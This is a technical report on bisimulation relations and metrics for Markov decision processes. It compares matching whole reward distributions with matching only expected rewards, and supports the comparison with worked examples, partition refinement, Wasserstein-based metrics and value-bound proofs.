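# Bisimulation in reinforcement learning: matching reward distributions or only expected rewards

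## Markov decision processes, state values and grouping states

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. It models a problem as a set of states that an agent moves between, and most problems of interest have far too many states to handle one by one. Bisimulation treats two states as one if each action gives the same rewards in both and leads to equivalent states.

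The rule is simple when every reward is a fixed number. When rewards are random, "the same rewards" can mean that the two states share the whole probability distribution of the reward or only its mean. Early definitions assumed fixed rewards or required the whole distribution to match, and later work showed that equal means are enough to preserve optimal values. The difference also matters for neural networks, because several training methods base their objective on bisimulation and have to compare rewards in one of these two ways.

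### The process and its values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward distribution R(·|s,a) and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent observes the state s and takes an action a. It then receives a random reward r drawn from R(·|s,a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

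Authors differ in how they write the reward. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, makes R a map from each state and action to a probability distribution over the real numbers. Many papers write a single number instead. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, connects the two conventions: the environment samples a reward, and the single number is the mean of what it samples. That mean is the expected reward,

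r̄(s,a) = E[r | s,a].

If the reward also depends on the next state, the expected reward r̄ averages over next states too. For example, suppose an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.3, and gives a reward of 10 if it does and 0 otherwise. Then r̄ = 3.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In each state, it may pick one action or give each action a probability, π(a|s). A policy could also use the whole past, but Farahmand notes that this brings no gain when the agent can see the true state. The goal is a policy with a large return, which is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Discounting keeps this sum finite when the process runs forever, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

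The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return from s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes a in s and follows π from then on. The best achievable values are V∗(s) and Q∗(s,a), and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′), with V∗(s′) = max Q∗(s′,a′).

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the largest Q∗.

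The reward distribution R does not appear in this equation; only r̄ does. To see why, write the return after taking a in s as r plus γ times the return from s′ onwards. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the random reward contributes its mean. Its spread has no effect, and neither does any correlation between the reward and the next state. The maximum does not change this, because it ranges over actions and the agent has to choose its action before the reward arrives. (With a maximum over the rewards themselves, the spread would count.)

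According to lecture notes for a University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning theory, one can ignore randomness in the rewards when defining values, provided that the mean reward, given everything that has happened so far, depends only on the current state and action. The notes add that this randomness may still matter when the agent has to learn a policy from samples. The agent sees only draws from R, not r̄, and it needs more draws when they vary widely.

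The equation has exactly one solution. Value iteration approaches it by starting from any guess of V∗, putting the guess into the right-hand side, taking the maximum over actions to get a new guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. Two processes with the same transitions, γ and r̄ have the same equation, and therefore the same optimal values, however much their reward distributions differ.

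### Merging states into classes

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe them. Thirty on-off features give more than a billion states, and a table of their values quickly becomes unmanageable. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. One response is to use a grouping function φ, which assigns each state to a class, and then solve a smaller process whose states are the classes. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any initial partition of the states and refines it only as far as needed for the smaller process to be used to solve the original.

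A general recipe for the smaller process comes from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They give each state s a weight ω(s), chosen so that the weights within each class add up to 1. The reward and transitions of a class c are then weighted averages over its members:

r̄(c,a) = Σ ω(s) r̄(s,a)

P(c′|c,a) = Σ ω(s) P(c′|s,a)

Both sums run over the states s in c, and P(c′|s,a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in c′. An optimal policy π_c for the smaller process gives the policy π(s) = π_c(φ(s)) for the original process, so in each state the agent takes the action that π_c assigns to that state's class.

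Nothing so far guarantees that this policy performs well. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example of what can go wrong. A grouping merges two states, 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4, and 3 and 4 are in different classes. With equal weights, the smaller process moves from the merged class to 3 or 4 with probability one half each. In the original process, the next state depends on whether the agent is in 2a or 2b, and hence on how it got there. The merged description therefore lacks the Markov property, whatever weights are chosen.

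The problem disappears if, for every action, all states in a class have the same r̄ and the same probability of moving into each class. Each weighted average is then taken over equal values, so the weights drop out because they add up to 1. Conditions of this kind define a bisimulation relation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces them to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on "lumpable" Markov chains, which are processes without actions that remain Markovian after some of their states are merged.

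One could also merge two states whenever their Q∗ agrees for every action. This loses no value, and it tolerates small errors. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, then the policy carried back from the smaller process falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in any state. The bound is quite sensitive to γ. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 2, where the largest possible value is 10. For the same ε and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 200, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 100.

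The more serious difficulty is that grouping states by Q∗ requires knowing Q∗, and the purpose of grouping was to find it. Bisimulation avoids this by using only rewards and transitions, which define the problem. However, it may keep apart states that have the same optimal values.

Comparing states "for every action" also requires a convention for matching actions between states. The Alberta notes point out that the definition of an MDP does not link action 1 in one state to action 1 in another. In two rooms that are mirror images, "left" in one does what "right" does in the other, so a rule that matches actions by name will not merge the two rooms. Looser versions of bisimulation match actions by what they do, but the versions relevant here match them by name.

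### Encoders, histories and distances

Modern systems rarely list their states. They receive camera images or long vectors of sensor readings, which a neural network called the encoder compresses. The encoder is a function φ that maps a state s to a smaller representation z = φ(s), usually a vector of numbers, from which other networks compute actions or values. The grouping function above is a special case, since an encoder that gives two states the same z has merged them. Real-valued vectors are rarely exactly equal, so in practice the distance between two representations is what matters.

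An encoder can learn from the reinforcement learning objective alone, through the errors in the values or actions computed from z. Researchers often add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective meant to shape the encoder. The total loss is the main loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss, where the researcher has to tune the weight λ. The auxiliary loss might penalise errors in predicting the next reward from z, or it might push the distance between two representations towards some target. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) use "auxiliary task" only for the first kind, which needs an extra prediction network, and "auxiliary loss" for anything trained jointly with the main objective. They also caution that auxiliary tasks are not guaranteed to help the main objective. This report uses the broader term, "auxiliary loss".

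In many problems the agent does not see the state. A robot in a maze may face a door that looks like several others and be unable to tell from its camera image which one it is. Under such partial observation the agent has to rely on the history h, which consists of the observations and actions so far. The encoder then maps histories to representations, z = φ(h). Some systems stack the last few images, which fails when something important happened earlier. Others use a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at every step. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses a convolutional network to process the images and a recurrent network to process the sequence, and trains the resulting representation together with one model that predicts the next representation and another that predicts the reward.

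The Bellman equation still holds with the history h in place of the state s. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, write it with a random reward r and the term E[r | h,a], so again only the mean reward enters. They leave past rewards out of the history, assuming that the agent cannot use them when it acts. If the agent does see its rewards, it may learn something about the hidden state from an unusual one, and then the whole reward distribution can affect what it should do next.

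Measuring how far apart two states are, rather than only whether they are the same, requires a distance between probability distributions, because actions have random outcomes. Bisimulation metrics use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand of total weight 1, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a grain takes work equal to its weight times the distance it travels. Computing it therefore requires a distance between individual points.

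Suppose states x and y are 3 apart. One action leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to x with probability 0.2 and to y with probability 0.8. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving a probability of 0.3 from x to y. The probability moved times the distance is then 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. We could also move all 0.5 from x to y and 0.2 from y to x, which gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest value that any such plan gives, which is 0.9 here.

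### Two states that are both worth 1

The following example shows the difference between the two meanings of "the same rewards". States s and t each have a single action, which leads to state u. The reward for this action is always 1 in s, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability in t. All rewards from u onwards are 0.

The value of u is 0. The Bellman equation gives V∗(s) = 1 + γ × 0 = 1, and V∗(t) = (½ × 0 + ½ × 2) + γ × 0 = 1. The transitions from s and t are identical, so the two states can differ only in their rewards.

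| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for certain | 0 or 2, with probability ½ each |
| Expected reward r̄ | 1 | 1 |
| Next state | u | u |
| Optimal value | 1 | 1 |

The two states satisfy expectation matching, which requires r̄ to be equal for every action, but not distribution matching, which requires the whole reward distribution to be equal for every action. The Wasserstein distance between their reward distributions is 1, because turning the rewards of t into those of s means moving half of the probability from 0 up to 1 and the other half from 2 down to 1. The difference between their mean rewards is 0.

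Should s and t count as the same state? That depends on what the grouping has to preserve.

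## Bisimulation relations, 1989 to 2009: from fixed rewards to matched reward distributions

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, a branch of computer science that studies systems of interacting processes, and originally did not involve rewards. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces it to Robin Milner in 1980 and David Park in 1981. They wanted to know when two processes behave alike, which requires something observable to compare. In decision processes, the reward serves as that observable.

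### Boxes with buttons

Concurrency theorists often picture a process as a black box with buttons. A tester presses a button, which may be locked. If the button goes down, the box moves to a new internal state. The tester never sees the state, only which buttons went down.

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, made these moves random. They put two states in the same class if, for every button, both states have the same probability of moving into each class. This sounds circular because the condition mentions the classes it defines. To avoid circularity, any grouping that satisfies the condition is called a bisimulation relation, and two states are bisimilar if at least one such grouping puts them in the same class.

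*A Logical Characterization of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Panangaden, 2016) gives an example with two starting states. From the first, button a leads with probability 1/3 to a dead end and with probability 2/3 to a state where button b works. From the second, button a leads to three states with probability 1/3 each, and b works in two of them. The starting states are bisimilar because the probability of reaching a state where b works is 2/3 from both. Bisimulation compares the total probability of reaching each class of equivalent states, however it is divided among the members.

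Larsen and Skou also showed that bisimilar states are the ones that no tester can tell apart. Their proof covered only discrete systems whose probabilities are all multiples of some fixed number. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, extended the result to continuous state spaces and simplified the tests. A test can press a button and then run another test on the state that follows. It can also copy the box and run one test on each copy, so the probability of passing both is the product of the two probabilities. Two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with the same probability. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, give an elementary proof for finite systems.

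Copying lets the tester detect more differences between boxes. In one box, pressing a leads to either of two states with equal probability. In one state, pressing b and then c works; in the other, b works but c is then locked. In a second box, pressing a always leads to the same state, and pressing b then locks c with probability ½. Pressing a, b, c succeeds half the time with either box. Now suppose the tester copies the box after pressing a, then presses b and c on both copies. The first box passes with probability ½, because the copies are in the same state and succeed or fail together. The second passes with probability ¼, because pressing b locks c at random in each copy independently.

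Every action is possible in every state of an MDP, so no button is ever locked. Van Breugel and colleagues note that if every button always worked, all processes would be bisimilar. The same is true of an MDP without rewards, because if we put all its states into one class, every action leads from that class back into it with probability 1, which satisfies the bisimulation condition. Every distinction that bisimulation makes in an MDP therefore starts from a difference in rewards, so it matters a great deal how rewards are compared.

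### Fixed rewards and partition refinement

Dean and Givan took the transition condition from process theory and kept it separate from the rewards. In their MDPs, the reward for each action and state is a single real number R(a,s). Their algorithm first groups states that have the same reward for every action, forming what they call the immediate reward partition. After that, it uses only the transitions.

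The algorithm checks pairs of classes. A class C is stable with respect to a class B and an action if every state in C has the same probability of moving into B under that action. If C is not stable, the algorithm splits it into the largest groups that are stable. It stops when every class is stable with respect to every class, including itself, for every action.

These splits never separate two states that could have stayed together. If two states in C share a class in the final partition, they have the same probability of moving into each class of that partition. B is either one of these classes or a union of several, so the two states also have the same probability of moving into B, and the split keeps them together. The algorithm therefore ends with the coarsest partition that works.

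The following process has five states and one action. With more actions, the algorithm would repeat each check for every action.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 with probability 0.5, 3 with 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 with probability 0.5, 3 with 0.3, 4 with 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The immediate reward partition is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. The probability of moving into {5} is 0 from states 1 and 2, and 0.5 from states 3 and 4, so the larger class splits into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The class {1, 2} then splits because state 2 moves into {3, 4} with probability 1 and state 1 does so with probability 0. States 3 and 4 stay together because both move into {5} with probability 0.5 and into {3, 4} with probability 0.5, although they divide the second 0.5 differently between states 3 and 4. The final partition is {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {5}.

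The smaller process has four states. With γ = 0.9, state 5 has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value v of the class {3, 4} satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5v), so v is about 8.18. State 2 has value 0.9v, about 7.36, and state 1 has value 0. Solving the original five equations gives the same values, with states 3 and 4 both at 8.18. Dean and Givan prove that the values always match. They also prove that splitting classes more than necessary does not change the solution, though it makes the reduced process larger.

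In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence for MDPs and settled on the one they called stochastic bisimulation. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) defines it by requiring that any two states s and t in the same class satisfy r(s,a) = r(t,a) and P(c|s,a) = P(c|t,a) for every action a and class c, where r(s,a) is the fixed reward.

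Putting every state in its own class always satisfies these conditions. The useful grouping is the one with the fewest classes, and partition refinement finds it in a number of operations proportional to |A||S|³, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 10 actions and 1,000 states, this is about 10 billion. Process theory had comparable algorithms for systems without rewards. Baier's *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Testing Probabilistic Bisimulation and Simulation* gives one whose running time grows as n²m for n states and m transitions.

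These computing requirements assume that a computer can list the states. Large problems are often given in factored form instead, as a set of features with rules for how each one changes. Even-Dar and Mansour report that Givan, Dean and Greig showed minimisation to be NP-hard in this case, so no efficient algorithm is known and most researchers think none exists. The heuristic they offered has no performance guarantee.

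None of this covers random rewards. One could use the mean r̄(s,a) as the fixed reward and run the algorithm unchanged. In the running example, s always gives a reward of 1, while t gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have mean 1, so they would start in the same class, and they would stay there because both lead to u.

### Random rewards

A different answer came in 2009 from Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their MDPs have a reward distribution for each state and action. To keep the notation simple, they assume that rewards take finitely many values. They keep the transition condition and replace the reward condition by

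Pr(r|s,a) = Pr(r|t,a) for every action a and every reward r.

This is distribution matching. When rewards are fixed, it reduces to the condition of 2003.

Castro and colleagues explain that MDP research usually leaves out the reward distribution because only the expected reward matters for computing values. They nevertheless want the whole distribution for analysing equivalence, because "its higher-order moments (e.g. the variance) may be important". They give no other justification and name no task in which the variance matters, though it does matter, for example, when the agent wants to avoid risk.

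In the running example, the new condition puts s and t in different classes, although V∗ is 1 for both.

This definition still preserves optimal values. States with the same reward distribution have the same mean reward, so the grouping is at worst finer than necessary, and Dean and Givan had already shown that extra splitting is harmless. The stricter condition also guarantees that if the agent takes the same sequence of actions from two states that are bisimilar in this sense, every finite sequence of rewards and classes has the same probability from both.

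The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. For one step, the probability of receiving r and moving into class c is Pr(r|s,a) × P(c|s,a), and both factors are the same for bisimilar states. By the induction hypothesis, all states in c give the same probabilities to the rest of the sequence, so it does not matter which one the process enters. Distribution matching is also necessary, because the probability of a length-one reward sequence is Pr(r|s,a). For example, the chance of receiving 2 on the first step is 0 from s and ½ from t.

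The product in this argument assumes that the reward and the next state are independent given s and a. The paper's notation reflects this by using separate functions for rewards and transitions. In many problems, though, the reward depends on where the action leads. Suppose an action leads to class A or class B with equal probability, and gives a reward of 1 on reaching A and 0 on reaching B. In another state, the same action has the same transition probabilities but gives 0 on reaching A and 1 on reaching B. The two states have the same reward distribution and the same probability of reaching each class, yet "reward 1, then class A" has probability ½ from the first and 0 from the second. In such problems, the guarantee requires matching the joint probability of reward and next class. Optimal values do not require this, because the Bellman equation uses r̄ and P separately.

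### Comparing trajectories

The guarantee suggests a simpler definition, in which two states are equivalent if every trajectory that can follow has the same probability from both. Process theorists call this trace equivalence. Castro and colleagues show that its relation to bisimulation in MDPs depends on what a trajectory includes.

If trajectory equivalence compares both rewards and the exact states visited, then trajectory-equivalent states are always bisimilar, but bisimilar states may not be trajectory equivalent. In the paper's example, every state gives a reward of 1, so all states are bisimilar. But one state moves to each of two others with probability ½, while another always moves to the same state, so these two are not trajectory equivalent. This version is useless for merging states, because two identical copies of a maze would count as different if their states had different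 names.

Suppose instead that the trajectory records only which group each visited state belongs to, where a group contains all states with the same reward distributions. Now the relationship reverses. Bisimilar states always give the same probabilities to these coarser trajectories, but states that do so need not be bisimilar. The counterexample, slightly simplified, has one action:

- State x pays 0 and moves to y₁ or y₂ with probability ½ each. Both pay 1. Then y₁ moves to z₁ and y₂ moves to z₂.
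- State x′ pays 0 and always moves to y′, which pays 1 and moves to z₁ or z₂ with probability ½ each.
- State z₁ pays 1 forever, and z₂ pays 2 forever.

Starting from either x or x′, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, … with probability ½ and 0, 1, 2, 2, … with probability ½. The sequences of groups also agree, because y₁, y₂, y′ and z₁ all give reward 1 and belong to the same group. But y₁ leads only to z₁, y₂ leads only to z₂, and y′ can lead to either. These three states are therefore not bisimilar, so x and x′ are not bisimilar either. As in the example of the two boxes, the outcome is settled after the first step in one process and only after the second in the other.

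Bisimulation distinguishes x from x′ even though they have the same value when there is only one action. The distinction can affect values once the agent has a choice. Add a second action, "exit", which gives a reward of 1.5 immediately and at every later step, except in x and x′, where it does the same as the original action. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance still gives the same reward sequences with the same probabilities from both states. But an agent that sees its state can do better from x than from x′. With γ = 0.9, exiting is worth 15, staying in z₁ is worth 10 and staying in z₂ is worth 20. From x, the agent exits if it lands in y₁, for 15, and continues if it lands in y₂, for 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The value of x is therefore 0.9 × (15 + 19)/2 = 15.3. From x′, the agent reaches y′, where the next state could still be z₁ or z₂. It does best to continue and then exit if it reaches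 z₁, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × (15 + 20)/2 = 16.75. The value of x′ is therefore 0.9 × 16.75, or about 15.1.

So two states can match on every reward sequence, for every fixed sequence of actions, and still have different optimal values. Castro and colleagues fix the action sequences in advance when they define trajectories because this is closest to trace equivalence, but they acknowledge that it is unusual for MDPs, where actions normally depend on the state. Bisimulation avoids this problem because it also compares the states reached along the way.

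The two ideas coincide if the comparison is repeated. The first partition groups states that have the same reward distributions. Each round then splits any group whose members give different probabilities to trajectories of groups, and the next round compares trajectories using the new, smaller groups. In the counterexample, the first round separates y₁, y₂ and y′, and the second separates x from x′. Castro and colleagues prove that this process settles on exactly the bisimulation partition. No fixed number of rounds is enough for all MDPs. They describe counterexamples for each number of rounds, with depth linear in that number and width exponential in it.

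They suggest that this could lead to a practical algorithm. Partition refinement needs the transition probabilities, whereas one could estimate the probabilities of trajectories by running the process many times. They leave the algorithm, and how many rounds it needs, to future work.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Under partial observability, the agent can summarise its history as a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Given a belief, the reward can be random even if every state has a fixed reward. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a state with reward 0 or one with reward 2, its next reward has the same distribution as the reward in t. A definition that allows only fixed rewards is therefore of limited use for beliefs.

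Castro and colleagues give two definitions of bisimulation between beliefs. Both require that, for every action, the two beliefs have the same reward distribution and the same probability of each observation. The weak version adds that the two beliefs must have the same probability of moving into each class of beliefs. The strong version instead adds that, after any action and observation, the two resulting beliefs must also be strongly bisimilar.

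The weak version ignores the link between what the agent sees and which state it reaches. Suppose that from one hidden state the agent sees either red and then a circle, or green and then a square, with equal probability. From another it sees either red and then a square, or green and then a circle, also with equal probability. All rewards are equal. Both states give red and green with probability ½ each, and both lead with probability ½ to a state where a circle comes next. They are therefore weakly bisimilar, although "red, then circle" has probability ½ from the first and 0 from the second. The strong version separates them. Castro and colleagues prove that two states are strongly bisimilar exactly when they give the same probabilities to all sequences of rewards and observations.

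The equivalence again depends on the independence assumption, which is harder to justify with hidden states. The proof multiplies the probability of a reward by the probability of an observation, but both can depend on the hidden state. Under one belief, reward 0 might come with red and reward 1 with green, and under another the reverse. If everything afterwards is the same, the two beliefs meet the strong definition but give different probabilities of getting reward 0 and red together. An agent that uses its rewards as evidence would also need to update its belief on them, but the paper's belief update uses only actions and observations.

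### How many classes noise creates

Distribution matching can produce many more classes than expectation matching. Suppose 1,000 states each have a single action that leads to u, as s and t do. The reward in each state is 1 − c or 1 + c with equal probability, and the spread c is different for each state. Expectation matching puts all 1,000 states in one class because their mean reward is 1, while distribution matching puts each state in its own class, so the algorithm merges none of them.

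The differences also separate earlier states. If we add another 1,000 states with reward 0, each leading to a different one of the first 1,000, the new states all have value γ but form 1,000 more classes because they lead to different classes. The same thing happens in the five-state process above if state 3 has a reward of −1 or 1 with equal probability instead of 0. States 3 and 4 then start in different classes, and the refinement ends with five classes instead of four, although every value is unchanged.

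The partition from distribution matching always satisfies the conditions for expectation matching too, so the coarsest partition under expectation matching has at most as many classes. If rewards are fixed, the two partitions have the same number of classes. If ten on-off features of the state affect only the spread of the reward, distribution matching can produce 1,024 classes where expectation matching produces one.

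Both forms of matching also have the weakness of requiring exact equality. Ferns and colleagues give an example with fixed rewards in which two states lead to a rewarding state with slightly different probabilities. The two states are not bisimilar, however small the difference or the reward. In practice, researchers estimate these numbers from data. If one estimates the chance of receiving 2 in two exact copies of state t, using 100 draws from each, the two estimates coincide only about 6% of the time, so partition refinement would usually separate the copies. Ferns and colleagues responded by replacing the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states.

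## Bisimulation metrics, 2004 to 2020: measuring how far apart two states are

Ferns and colleagues use an example with four states and one action to show how fragile exact equivalence is. State H gives a reward of r at every step and always leads back to itself. State L also leads back to itself but gives a reward of 0. States x and y give a reward of 0 and then lead to L or H. The probability of reaching L is p from x and q from y.

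If r is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If r is positive, however small, H forms its own class, and x and y are bisimilar only if p equals q. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, raising r from 0 to 0.0001 splits the single class into four. But at γ = 0.9 no two of the four values differ by more than 0.001, so treating all the states as one would lose very little.

A distance between states avoids this jump. It assigns each pair of states a number that is 0 or more and does not depend on their order. The distance between two states is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third state, and two different states may be at distance 0. Mathematicians call such a function a pseudometric, but most papers call it a metric. Ferns and colleagues require the distance to be 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar. A function that is 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others meets this requirement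 but is as fragile as bisimulation itself, so they also want the distance to change smoothly with the rewards and transition probabilities.

Process theorists had already defined distances like this for systems without rewards. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) credits Desharnais and colleagues, from 1999 on, and van Breugel and Worrell, in 2001, with this work.

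### The operator and its fixed point

Ferns and colleagues start from a rule that turns any distance d into a new distance F(d):

F(d)(s,t) = max over a of [ c_R |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + c_T W_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ]

The first term is the reward gap. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, which weights each movement of probability from one state to another by the distance d between them. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms. A bisimulation metric is a distance that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(d) = d.

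The original paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and requires c_R + c_T ≤ 1, which keeps every distance at or below 1. It suggests c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) sets c_R = 1 instead. With c_T = γ in both cases, the only effect is to divide every distance by 1 − γ, which puts distances in the same units as values. This report therefore uses c_R = 1 and c_T = γ from here on.

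The definition looks circular because d appears on both sides. The 2004 paper resolves this by starting with d₀ = 0 for every pair and applying F repeatedly. Increasing the distances between states never decreases the distance between probability distributions over them, so F never turns larger distances into smaller ones. Since d₁ is at least d₀, d₂ is at least d₁, and so on. The sequence never decreases and cannot exceed a fixed bound, so it has a limit, and F leaves that limit unchanged.

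A second argument shows that there is only one such distance. Suppose d and d′ differ by at most ε on every pair of states. Any plan for moving one distribution onto another moves a total probability of 1, so the average distance moved changes by at most ε when d′ replaces d. The Wasserstein distances then also differ by at most ε, so F(d) and F(d′) differ by at most γε. Each application of F therefore shrinks disagreements by a factor of γ, as value iteration does. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point if the space of distances is complete, meaning that sequences whose members get ever closer together have a limit in it. *MICo* (2021), a paper about a distance that one can estimate from samples, notes that this space is complete.

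The limit is 0 exactly for bisimilar states. If d(s,t) = 0, then for every action the rewards agree and the Wasserstein distance is 0, so s and t have the same probability of reaching each group of states that are 0 apart. Being 0 apart is therefore a bisimulation relation. Conversely, bisimilar states start at distance 0 and stay there in every round, because their rewards agree and all the probability can move within classes, where states are 0 apart.

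### Two rounds by hand

In the four-state process with r = 1, p = 0.5, q = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, all the Wasserstein distances are 0 in the first round. So d₁ equals the reward gap, which is 1 for pairs that include H and 0 for the rest.

In the second round, L and H have rewards that differ by 1, and each leads back to itself, so d₂(L,H) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. States x and y have the same reward. Moving a probability of 0.1 from H to L turns the next-state distribution of x into that of y, so the distance between the distributions is 0.1 × d₁(L,H) = 0.1, and d₂(x,y) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

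| Pair | d₁ | d₂ | Limit | Difference in V∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, H | 1 | 1.9 | 10 | 10 |
| x, L | 0 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| y, L | 0 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| x, H | 1 | 1.45 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| y, H | 1 | 1.54 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| x, y | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The limit for L and H solves d = 1 + 0.9d, so it is 10, and the other limits follow from it. If r is 0.0001 instead of 1, every distance is 10,000 times smaller, so x and y are 0.00009 apart. The distances shrink smoothly to 0 as r does.

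After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ/(1−γ) times the largest reward gap. Here it takes 66 rounds to get every distance within 0.01 of its true value.

Each round is slow because it solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues estimate that a round takes about |A||S|⁴ log|S| operations, whereas all of partition refinement takes about |A||S|³. In the later paper's experiments, the exact computation took 41 seconds for a grid world with 36 states at γ = 0.9, and it failed to finish with 100 states. Estimating each next-state distribution from 10 samples made the larger grids feasible and gave groupings of almost the same quality.

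Computing the metric exactly is still hard. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that the metric is the value of a game played on pairs of states. One player picks actions to maximize the discounted sum of reward gaps, and the other picks the transport plan, which decides how the next states pair up, to minimize it. The metric can therefore be computed with policy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates and improves a strategy. This cut the time from 333 seconds to 15 on a 25-state map, and from 5,298 seconds to 392 on a 100-state map. With 400 states, the older method ran past a two-hour limit and the new one ran out of memory.

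### The value bound

The main reason to use this metric is that it limits how much optimal values can differ:

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s,t).

The proof runs value iteration and the iteration for d side by side, both starting from 0. Let V_n and d_n be the results after n rounds. We show by induction that |V_n(u) − V_n(v)| ≤ d_n(u,v) for every pair of states u and v. This holds at n = 0 because both sides are 0. Assuming it holds at n, proving it for n + 1 takes three steps.

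1. Fix an action a. The two quantities that value iteration computes for s and t are r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(u|s,a)V_n(u) and r̄(t,a) + γ Σ P(v|t,a)V_n(v). They differ by at most |r̄(s,a) − r̄(t,a)| plus γ times the difference between the two sums.
2. Let λ(u,v) be the probability that the cheapest transport plan moves from u to v. The difference between the sums equals Σ λ(u,v)(V_n(u) − V_n(v)), because λ starts from the next-state distribution of s and ends at that of t. By assumption this is at most Σ λ(u,v) d_n(u,v), which is the Wasserstein distance.
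3. The two maxima over actions differ by at most the largest difference for any single action. So |V_{n+1}(s) − V_{n+1}(t)| is at most the largest value over a of |r̄(s,a) − r̄(t,a)| + γ times the Wasserstein distance, which is d_{n+1}(s,t).

The inequality therefore holds in every round, and in the limit it becomes the bound.

Ferns and colleagues prove this for fixed rewards, but the proof uses the rewards only in step 1, where value iteration depends on their means. The same proof therefore works for random rewards if the reward gap is the difference between the means. It also implies that s and t have equal optimal values when d(s,t) = 0, which is the exact result for bisimulation relations.

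Stopping before step 3 gives the same bound on the difference between Q∗(s,a) and Q∗(t,a) for every action a. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) states the result in this stronger form.

The bound needs c_T to be at least γ. If c_T were 0, the distance between x and L would be 0, although their values differ by 4.5.

Ferns and colleagues also use the metric to merge states that are close but not bisimilar. They pick seed states and group each seed with every state within ε of it. The value of a group then differs from the value of each of its members by at most 2ε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2.

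### Two reward gaps for random rewards

When rewards are random, the reward gap for an action can be defined as the difference of means, |r̄(s,a) − r̄(t,a)|, or as the Wasserstein distance between the reward distributions R(·|s,a) and R(·|t,a). *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions replacing the plain difference with a metric between reward distributions.

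The difference between the means of two reward distributions is never larger than the Wasserstein distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest value of E|r − r′| over all joint distributions in which r follows the first reward distribution and r′ follows the second. For every such joint distribution, E|r − r′| is at least |E[r] − E[r′]|, the difference of means, because an average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) proves the same inequality for distributions over vectors.

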